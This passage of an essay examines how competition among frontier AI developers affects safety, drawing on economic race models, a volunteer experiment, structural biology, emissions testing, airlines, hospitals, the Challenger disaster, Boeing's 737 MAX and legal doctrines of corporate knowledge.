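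The acceleration in that example is hard to believe. Spending 25% on safety and 75% on capability leaves nothing for serving customers, and no real company would stop serving them. The companies in the example do so because Gan leaves customer revenue during the takeoff out of their goals. Audits might also delay a release directly, if a company had to wait for an auditor's approval. But the more modest claim, that an audit with no conditions on timing doesn't change the reward for speed, seems right.

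In the main version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that with more competitors, companies shift resources from safety to speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) In that paper's model, once the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect that succeeding would leave them worse off.

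### When rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and stick to it. Real companies watch each other and can change their minds, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety advances at its own steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm goes beyond what is safe, but not before, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means holding capability back so that safety keeps up.

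As an invented example, suppose that developing at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, and if both keep pace with safety, by 5%. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever the leading firm has developed beyond what is safe.

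If that risk is below 5% a year, the firms race. Racing together is more profitable than pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. If the risk is above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever no longer is. Slowing to the safe speed means giving up 10 percentage points of profit growth, but this is worthwhile for a leader even if its rival never slows.

Between 5% and 10%, either outcome can last because each firm prefers to match what the other does. Both would rather pace together than race, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the safe speed as a fraction of top speed, α is a firm's gain from its own progress and β is its loss from its rival's progress.

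In the middle range, the AI race is a different and easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma people often call it, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Two firms that trust each other to pace themselves need no penalties beyond the threat of going back to racing. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, but that conclusion depends partly on companies being unable to react when one of them breaks the pledge.

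Good intentions also help more in this model than in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms ignore the harm to everyone else, and they point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave that harm any weight. But a firm that starts too far beyond what is safe may keep racing even when pacing is possible, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. So it matters a lot how far capabilities have already outrun safety, and nobody has a good measure of that.

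Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. If a firm can develop an AI model in secret for some time before its rival sees it, it can race during that period and build a lead that is permanent by the time the rival responds. In the middle range, firms will therefore keep pacing themselves only if this delay is short enough. In the invented example, with profits discounted at 15% a year, firms could tolerate a delay of about six years at a 7.5% risk, about one year at 5.5%, and almost none close to 5%.

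Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than a month before any outside organisation got access. A delay like that would matter only near the boundary, but a firm determined to cheat could hide its work for longer.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles for legislation, which include a speed limit and evaluators with the same access as employees.

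This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because their teams choose only once and can use information only to judge how much they need to gamble. Firms that can react to each other also use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of the bargain. Gan finds that companies would slow to the common-rule speed if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. But Gan adds that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and also helps foreign rivals.

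Trust matters as well as visibility. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop for good but suspects its rival is a fanatic who never stops. If trust is low enough, two rational firms race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had been sure the other was not a fanatic.

The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. On the same occasion, Amodei said he would also prefer that but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called racing forward at all costs "absurd".

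One would expect such remarks from leaders stuck in the middle range, but a company that preferred to race could also make them, knowing that nobody was about to take up the offer.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Suppose the first deployment of a very powerful AI carries a 30% chance of ruin for both sides, whichever side deploys it. If one side waits, the other deploys and the risk is still 30%. Since waiting doesn't reduce the danger, each side's decision depends only on the prize. In this model, raising the risk to 60% would not slow either side down, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms become more cautious as the danger grows.

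The models disagree because they differ on whether one company can reduce the danger by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can, because the most advanced firm determines the risk, while in Tan's model waiting doesn't help because a rival is ready to deploy at once. An outsider judging a release therefore needs to know whether the company was clearly ahead or had a rival close behind.

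Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. Events in 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, forced the company to pause its own training. He later said that the industry might have to pace development, but OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in quick succession.

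### Whether caution has to cost a company the race

Armstrong, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh all assume that safer companies are slower, and that customers, courts and reputation do not make up for the lost time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examine both assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They think responsible development usually requires a company to pay for testing and research, accept limits on what its product does and sometimes abandon a product. Claude Fable 5's conservative safeguards are an example of such a limit.

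Other safety work makes a product easier to sell. A company that trains its assistant not to insult customers or give them bad legal advice makes it both safer and more useful. The assumption that safety work slows a company down fits better when the company has to wait for test results or hold back an ability that customers want.

Arriving first may also be worth less than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the regulations are clear. AI development may have no finish line, in which case a company would have to keep winning its lead again. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a head start lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Outsiders can get some idea of how much a head start matters by watching how readily customers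 switch when a better AI model appears.

Competition can even encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers companies that buy access to an AI model and build products on it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. Gan's companies hurry because they also compete for customers, but in Tsoy's model a company gets ahead by being safer.

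The company that supplies the AI model has a weaker incentive to work on safety. In Tsoy's main version, it suffers no direct loss from accidents and benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with the agencies. It receives only part of what its safety work is worth, so it may do too little. Tsoy analyzes only ordinary errors, not catastrophes. Frontier developers are mostly in the supplier's position, although they also sell directly to the public.

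Anthropic is the obvious test of whether the market rewards a reputation for caution. Its founders hoped to show that a careful company could succeed and to make others compete on safety, which Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company has succeeded, and in a sceptical reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that it was by then winning the AI race.

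So a reputation for caution has at least not ruined the company. But customers may have bought its products because they were good, and would perhaps have bought them from a less careful company too. Amodei no longer thinks that competing on safety is enough, and he wrote the essay to argue that companies must slow down. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but would not trust the industry to regulate itself.

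Customers can reward only the safety they can see and care about. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge how safe a complex AI system is. They also point out that companies tend to neglect harm to people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, where the victim is usually not the customer.

Courts could restore some of the caution lost to competition by making developers pay for the harm they cause. In Tan's model of a race between two sides, liability would restore caution if it were at least as large as the two sides' combined loss. For a catastrophe, that would be far more than any company could pay.

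The pressure on a company therefore varies with the type of danger. Inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, so competition may push a developer to fix them. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and extra tests for that danger bring in few sales. An outsider should expect a hurried company to cut those tests first.

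## Checking the models against experiments and industry data

The models of racing predict that people who want to be careful will take more risks when a rival might overtake them. Researchers can't check this by rerunning the AI race without competitors, so they have put volunteers into a simplified race and measured how competition affects the quality of work in other fields, including some where mistakes kill people. Their results give an outsider a rough idea of how strongly competition affects ordinary, well-meaning people, and of when it makes them more careful instead.

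### An AI race played by volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players choose simultaneously between Safe development, which moves their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earns more points in that round (2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move). From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them.

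The danger comes at the finish. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything she has earned. The chance of this is

maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The researchers set the maximum risk at 10% for some pairs, 60% for others and 90% for the rest.

Even at 90%, playing Unsafe is tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, she wins the whole prize unless she loses everything, which has a 10% chance of happening. Her expected earnings rise to about 99 points, while her rival earns fewer than 9. But if both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7.

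Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitude to gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict how they played. Both predictions failed. People played Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and did so frequently in every condition. (The researchers added the 10% condition later.)

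They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. If a player was level with her rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 or 1.9, depending on the version of the analysis. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks when both had just played Safe. Each step of lead then cut a player's odds of switching to Unsafe by between a fifth and a quarter. Among players who had just played Unsafe, this pattern disappeared and may have reversed.

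These later findings deserve less trust than a successful prediction would, because any large data set contains chance patterns and researchers who search long enough will find some. The usual safeguard is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong. For the reaction to a rival's move, this is 0.1% or 0.2% of the time, which is still convincing if the researchers tried as many as 25 patterns. The paper's title is based on a weaker result, the effect of falling behind. For that, the figure is 4.8% in one version of the analysis and 11.3% in another, and neither would be convincing if the researchers had tried even two patterns.

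The reaction to rivals also fits other research, in which people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas often copy the other player's last move. The reaction also resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm prefers to match its rival. Fernández Domingos and Han built their own model from four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival, and it reproduced the broad pattern of play. But they chose the strategies after seeing the results, so the fit is only weak evidence for the model.

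A bigger gap in the experiment is that nobody played without a rival, so it can suggest how people behave once they are competing but cannot show that competition made them less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the worst dangers from AI would fall largely on others. And volunteers playing for points don't have to worry about lawyers, regulators or their reputation as an executive does.

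*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the same game, along with versions for up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Two models could play Unsafe equally often overall yet react quite differently to a rival's moves. A model could state the rules correctly and then lose track of the score, and relabelling the two choices could change how it played. These results are also exploratory, and give little reason to use language models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

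### Biologists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. They have strong reasons to want their work to be accurate, but the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Their field is unusually good for studying the effects of competition because they deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

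In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They counted a structure as contested if a second team had deposited a near-identical one before the first team's became public, since both teams must then have been working on it at the same time. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories counted as contested.

This measure misses rivals who gave up early, and it can't show how worried a team was. Hill and Stein therefore relied mainly on a protein's importance. They estimated this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the protein's structure, using facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th.

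Scientists finished the structures of the most important proteins about two and a half months sooner than those of less important ones, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, in case important proteins were harder to solve, but this made little difference. They also had a natural comparison in the structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams had much less reason to worry about being first, and they published about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists.

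| Important proteins compared with unimportant ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2.5 months less | About 2 months more | Over 4 months less |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.7 lower | About 0.3 lower | 0.4 lower |

If important proteins are harder in some hidden way, they should be harder for both groups, so taking the difference between the groups removes that effect. The best estimate is then that competition shortened the work by about 20% and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison isn't perfect, because the structural-genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins. But they may have cared a little about being first, in which case 0.4 is too low.

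On the least important proteins, scientists in ordinary laboratories did work about as good as that of the structural-genomics groups. The same senior scientists also produced lower-quality work on their important projects than on their unimportant ones. The difference in quality therefore seems to have come from the situation, as the models of racing would predict, rather than from careless scientists.

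Hill and Stein also ran the comparison that the AI race game lacked. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Those with no likely rival said they would finish in 17 months, while those who expected one said 11. The scientists who expected a rival also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Their score was 3.4% lower overall, and 5–10% lower for repeating or adding experiments.

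Only 309 of the roughly 3,000 scientists contacted gave complete answers, and planning an imaginary project is easier than running a real one. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit skipping checks, or have expected to save much of the time by working harder. But a wider survey of 8,237 scientists in ten fields gave broadly similar results.

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, although the first improvement took three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The range is wide because they counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on how a repeat is defined, at $80,000 to $160,000 each. The estimate assumes that more careful work the first time would have made the repeats unnecessary.

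An AI company can often fix a rushed release too, for instance by updating a filter. But it cannot recall published weights, and a fix three years later would not help the victims of a biological attack.

Scientists also seem to be too pessimistic about losing races to publish. For *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), a companion study of 1,611 races, Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine submitting a paper. On average, the scientists put the chance that a rival would publish before them at 27%, while the rate in the archive is about 3%. They expected a beaten paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner's, but the actual difference was 21%. The imagined cases don't match the real ones exactly, but the scientists were still too pessimistic when compared with only the most similar races.

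If AI companies' leaders make the same mistake, they are hurrying because they overestimate the pressure they face. An outsider can estimate how close a company's rivals were, but to explain its decision she also needs to know how close its leaders thought those rivals were. A large gap between the estimate and the leaders' belief would weaken the company's defence, especially if the leaders had made little effort to check.

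### Garages, airlines and hospitals

AI companies compete for customers rather than for credit, as scientists do, so what customers want matters a great deal. In New York State, private garages do the legally required emissions tests. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing their cars. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and may take hundreds or thousands of dollars of repair work elsewhere.

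*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. A car's chance of passing rose by about 0.07 percentage points with each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Since 7% of cars failed, garages passed about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed for each additional competitor.

The effect is small, and pass rates can't prove that any particular garage cheated. But the details suggest that competition made garages more lenient. Garages that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had a greater effect on cars whose results were easier to fake, and very little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient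 when they faced competition.

Frontier developers have a similar problem with safeguards that block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. A customer tired of refusals may move to a less cautious rival, and the people endangered by looser safeguards have no say in that choice. If AI companies behaved like New York garages, newcomers trying to win customers would loosen their safeguards first.

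Airlines have more to lose from poor safety, because accidents can kill their customers. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She found that less profitable airlines had more accidents the following year, after adjusting for the number and length of their flights and their experience. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample.

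Rose had to include non-fatal accidents, because the average airline had a fatal one only about once in six years. Her study is also about shortage of money, which can result from a recession or expensive fuel as well as from competition. She wrote that her results were not an argument for or against the 1978 deregulation that let American airlines compete on fares and routes.

A later study found a more complicated link between money and safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The risk was highest for airlines close to their profit targets, though Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach them. On this evidence, an outsider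 shouldn't assume that the most desperate company is the most dangerous.

Flying did not become more dangerous once airlines could compete freely. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted an average of 3.8 fatal accidents a year after deregulation, compared with 6.3 before. Better aircraft probably account for much of the improvement, so these figures don't show that competition made flying safer, but they make it unlikely that competition made it much more dangerous. Airlines still had to meet federal safety standards, and Rose notes that passengers, staff and insurers have strong reasons to punish an airline they think is unsafe.

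Competition seems to have lowered death rates in English hospitals. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) report this finding in *Death by Market Power*, a study of a 2006 reform that encouraged the hospitals to compete for patients. Like New York garages, the hospitals had to compete at fixed prices, but competition had the opposite effect on safety because patients want to survive, while drivers want a certificate. Bennett and colleagues also list health outcomes among the kinds of quality that competition can improve.

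### When competition lowers safety

Competition is most likely to lower safety if buyers can't see how safe a product is, if the harm falls mainly on people other than the buyers, or if being first brings a large reward. Any one of these conditions can be enough to lower safety.

| Setting | Is quality hard to see? | Does the harm fall mainly on others? | Is there a large reward for being first? | Effect of competition on quality or safety |
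|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | Not for experts | Partly | Yes | Lower |
| Emissions tests | Not for drivers | Yes | No | Lower |
| English hospitals | Partly | No | No | Higher |
| Frontier AI, severe dangers | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Probably lower |

Four settings can't prove a general rule, especially when the last one is a prediction. The measured effects are also modest. Competition made biologists about 20% faster, while racing in Gan's model shortens the takeoff period by about three quarters. Nothing in these studies suggests that competition usually makes well-meaning people abandon caution altogether. It is more likely to make them less cautious, although the prize in AI may be far larger than a scientific publication.

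Severe dangers from AI are hard for customers to see. A company can try a coding assistant for a week and learn whether it makes mistakes, but that trial won't reveal whether the model would help somebody build a weapon. System cards help expert readers, but better disclosure still may not be enough, since structural biologists hurried even though other experts could look up the quality of their work in a public archive.

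Most of the harm from those dangers would fall on people who never bought the product. Even airlines, whose own passengers die in a crash, pay much less for an accident than it costs society, according to Stamolampros, a researcher at Leeds University Business School. For an AI company the gap could be much wider, because a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Less competition wouldn't necessarily close that gap. Three German carmakers, for example, agreed to fit small tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, which gave drivers more boot space but exposed other people to more pollution.

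How much an AI company gains by being first is the least certain of the three. Frontier developers now replace their models every few months, so a lead in quality may not last long. Customers who can switch easily also have little reason to stay with whoever launched first. A lead would be worth far more if a company could use its model to build the next one faster and keep extending its lead. Leaders who expect this will feel strong pressure to hurry even if they are wrong, just as biologists did when they overestimated how much they would lose by coming second. Leaders' statements to investors and staff about the value of a lead may therefore explain a rushed release better than the lead's actual value does.

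## How careful people inside a company come to accept more risk

The structural biologists who raced to publish could mostly decide how many checks to run. At a frontier developer, a release decision passes through testers, team leaders and executives, each of whom sees only part of the evidence. Such an organisation can end up accepting a danger that its members would have refused if they had seen all of it at the start. The best-documented example comes from NASA, a US government agency with no shareholders.

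### The rubber rings on the space shuttle

Each space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters made of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to stop burning gas escaping, with the second as a backup to the first. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed on one of *Challenger*'s boosters. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

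The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the failure back to 1977. In a test that year, the joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap would matter much, and the design stayed the same.

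Neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings in flight. When it did, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable:

| Date | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burns 0.053 inches off a ring | Nobody mentions it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas damages rings in two joints | Thiokol calculates that a ring can lose at most 0.090 inches, and NASA accepts "some O-ring erosion" |
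| January 1985 | At 53°F (12°C), gas gets past the first ring in several joints | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A ring at a booster's nozzle loses 0.171 inches and never seals | Marshall puts a formal constraint on launches, then waives it for each of the next six flights |
| Late 1985 | Rings are still burning | Thiokol asks NASA to close the problem before anyone has fixed it |

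There was an argument for every step. In 1984, for instance, a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, about 5% more than the calculated maximum loss. When a nozzle ring lost nearly twice that maximum, engineers blamed a weak leak test before the flight and raised the test pressure. But both organisations knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, which let more gas through. As the test pressure at the nozzle joints went up in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

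Bad news also lost detail as it moved up through management. After the cold launch of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern. Officials at the top-level review got a one-page chart with nothing about temperature.

The shuttle kept returning safely, but surviving a risk is weak evidence that the risk is small. If every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have had a 29% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. A developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has learned even less, because with a 5% risk per release it would have had a 54% chance of the same result.

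### The call on the eve of launch

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The evening before, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest the rings had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a flight, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April.

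Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again. Then a senior vice-president asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended a launch.

Lund later told the Presidential Commission that the burden of proof had switched that evening. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready, but this time its staff tried to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. When someone asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he had none.

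The flight records contained a better argument. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, and among those, temperature seemed to make no difference. The Commission later found that gas had damaged the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature didn't matter, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The Commission chose where to divide warm from cold with hindsight, but anyone with the records could have plotted damage against temperature for every flight that evening.

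### A mistake or a gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger disaster as an example of misconduct. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's account seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives and finding that NASA consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. Engineers could inspect the shuttle's O-rings only after a flight. Each time they found damage, they looked for the cause and made a fix, and the shuttle returned from the next flight too.

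Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger launch made "the normalisation of deviance" a common phrase for the way people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume from 2006, lists production pressure, rule-following and loyalty to the hierarchy among the causes she found. Discipline did not protect against the problem, because people following a procedure that requires data tend to overrule an engineer who has only photographs of blackened grease and a strong suspicion.

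The competing view is that the managers knew they were gambling. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the flights to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a critical part with no reliable backup, whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of a possible "loss of human life". Marshall also broke NASA's rule that it report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of this one.

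But the Commission also concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to think the risk was critical. Mulloy believed that the rings would seal before the joint had time to open. Two tests at 30°F seemed to support him, though neither used a real joint.

Vaughan's account explains the years of small steps better than the gambling account. Nobody planned in 1981 to fly with rings that didn't seal. Her account explains the last night less easily, because Lund and his colleagues set aside a warning they had just endorsed. Even so, recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, and people who have explained away every earlier sign may sincerely believe the risk is small. This gives a drifting organisation a troubling excuse, since the longer it ignores warnings, the more honestly its managers can say they saw no danger. The excuse fails if someone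 like Boisjoly tells them plainly about the danger before they decide.

### Drifting towards the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why this happens in so many industries. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload is more than staff will put up with beyond the second, and an accident can happen beyond the third.

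People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen likens to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Over time the work drifts towards the limit of what is safe, because managers push staff away from financial failure and staff prefer whatever takes less effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

Staff rarely notice how close they are to an accident, because hazardous workplaces have several layers of protection and a lapse in one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards against a dangerous request, each run by a different team, and each misses one request in ten. Together they let through one in 1,000. If one team lets its safeguard weaken until it misses half, the figure rises to one in 200, and the team can reasonably say that the other two will catch the rest. If all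 three teams reason this way and their safeguards weaken equally, one in eight gets through.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments had separately allowed heavier lorries, extra passengers, a tight timetable and hurried routines for leaving port. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how the others' choices had reduced the ship's margin for error. In such conditions, an ordinary slip by one person can start an accident. He argues that if that slip had not happened, another would probably have caused an accident later.

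His account is qualitative and doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift. He drew it partly from court reports on disasters, which leave out organisations that noticed the problem and pulled back. He also blames competition for Chernobyl, which is an odd example because the power station was run by the Soviet state. The case suggests that deadlines and budgets can cause drift even without a commercial rival.

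Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up. He would rather mark the boundary of safe operation clearly and let staff practise working near it. Safety frameworks are an attempt to mark that boundary for AI, but they fail if the company moves their thresholds whenever a model gets close.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing responded to competition from the Airbus A320neo, a new version of the A320, by putting larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a design first certified in 1967. The engines changed how the aircraft handled in certain conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

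Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the new one without expensive simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a June 2013 Boeing email about a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra training. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to the plan. When the aircraft entered service in 2017, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

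Later warnings stayed inside the company. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with its customers or the FAA, and no rule required it to. In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked colleagues about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but the FAA did not hear of these questions.

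Both problems occurred on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

The committee's staff found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and keep the production line moving. The staff worked for the Democratic majority and wrote to make a case against Boeing, but they had about 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's own. They couldn't establish how Boeing would have behaved without competition from Airbus.

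Some of this was deliberate rather than drift, such as presenting new software as part of an old system to avoid scrutiny. The people who made that choice may still have believed the aircraft was safe, since Boeing assumed pilots could handle a malfunction. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification met the regulations. The committee's staff accepted that the aircraft was compliant and put part of the blame on the regulations. An AI developer that has fully followed its own safety framework can be in the same position, because the framework itself may be inadequate.

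### What a company knows

According to the House committee's staff, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The test pilot knew how long he had taken to react to it, and other employees knew that it relied on a single sensor. Whether Boeing knew that MCAS was dangerous depends on whether what its employees knew separately counts as the company's knowledge.

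The same problem could easily arise at an AI developer. Suppose testers find that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons fails in several languages. They log the failure but don't know how much the release depends on the filter. A coordinator, without reading the log closely, averages the result with 40 better ones and writes a one-page summary that marks the filter green. The executive who approves the release knows the company is relying on the filter, but she sees only the summary.

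Most American federal courts attribute knowledge to a company only if one employee knew everything the charge requires. Here nobody did, so under this rule the company did not know that it was relying on a broken filter. If one tester had happened to read the release plan, the company would have known, even though the executive was no better informed. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that this rule lets companies spread information so thinly that no single employee knows enough.

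The collective knowledge doctrine, which few courts have used, combines what a company's employees each know. Its leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. The doctrine would treat the developer as knowing about the broken filter, even if the failure had been one line in a million that nobody had any reason to read.

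Diamantis thinks both rules confuse information with knowledge. Somebody who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to work out whether she has five dollars, but she doesn't know until she adds up the amounts. He would ask how much effort the company would have needed to put the information together, and how obvious the answer would have been to similar companies with the same information. The less effort needed and the more obvious the answer, the stronger the case for saying the company knew.

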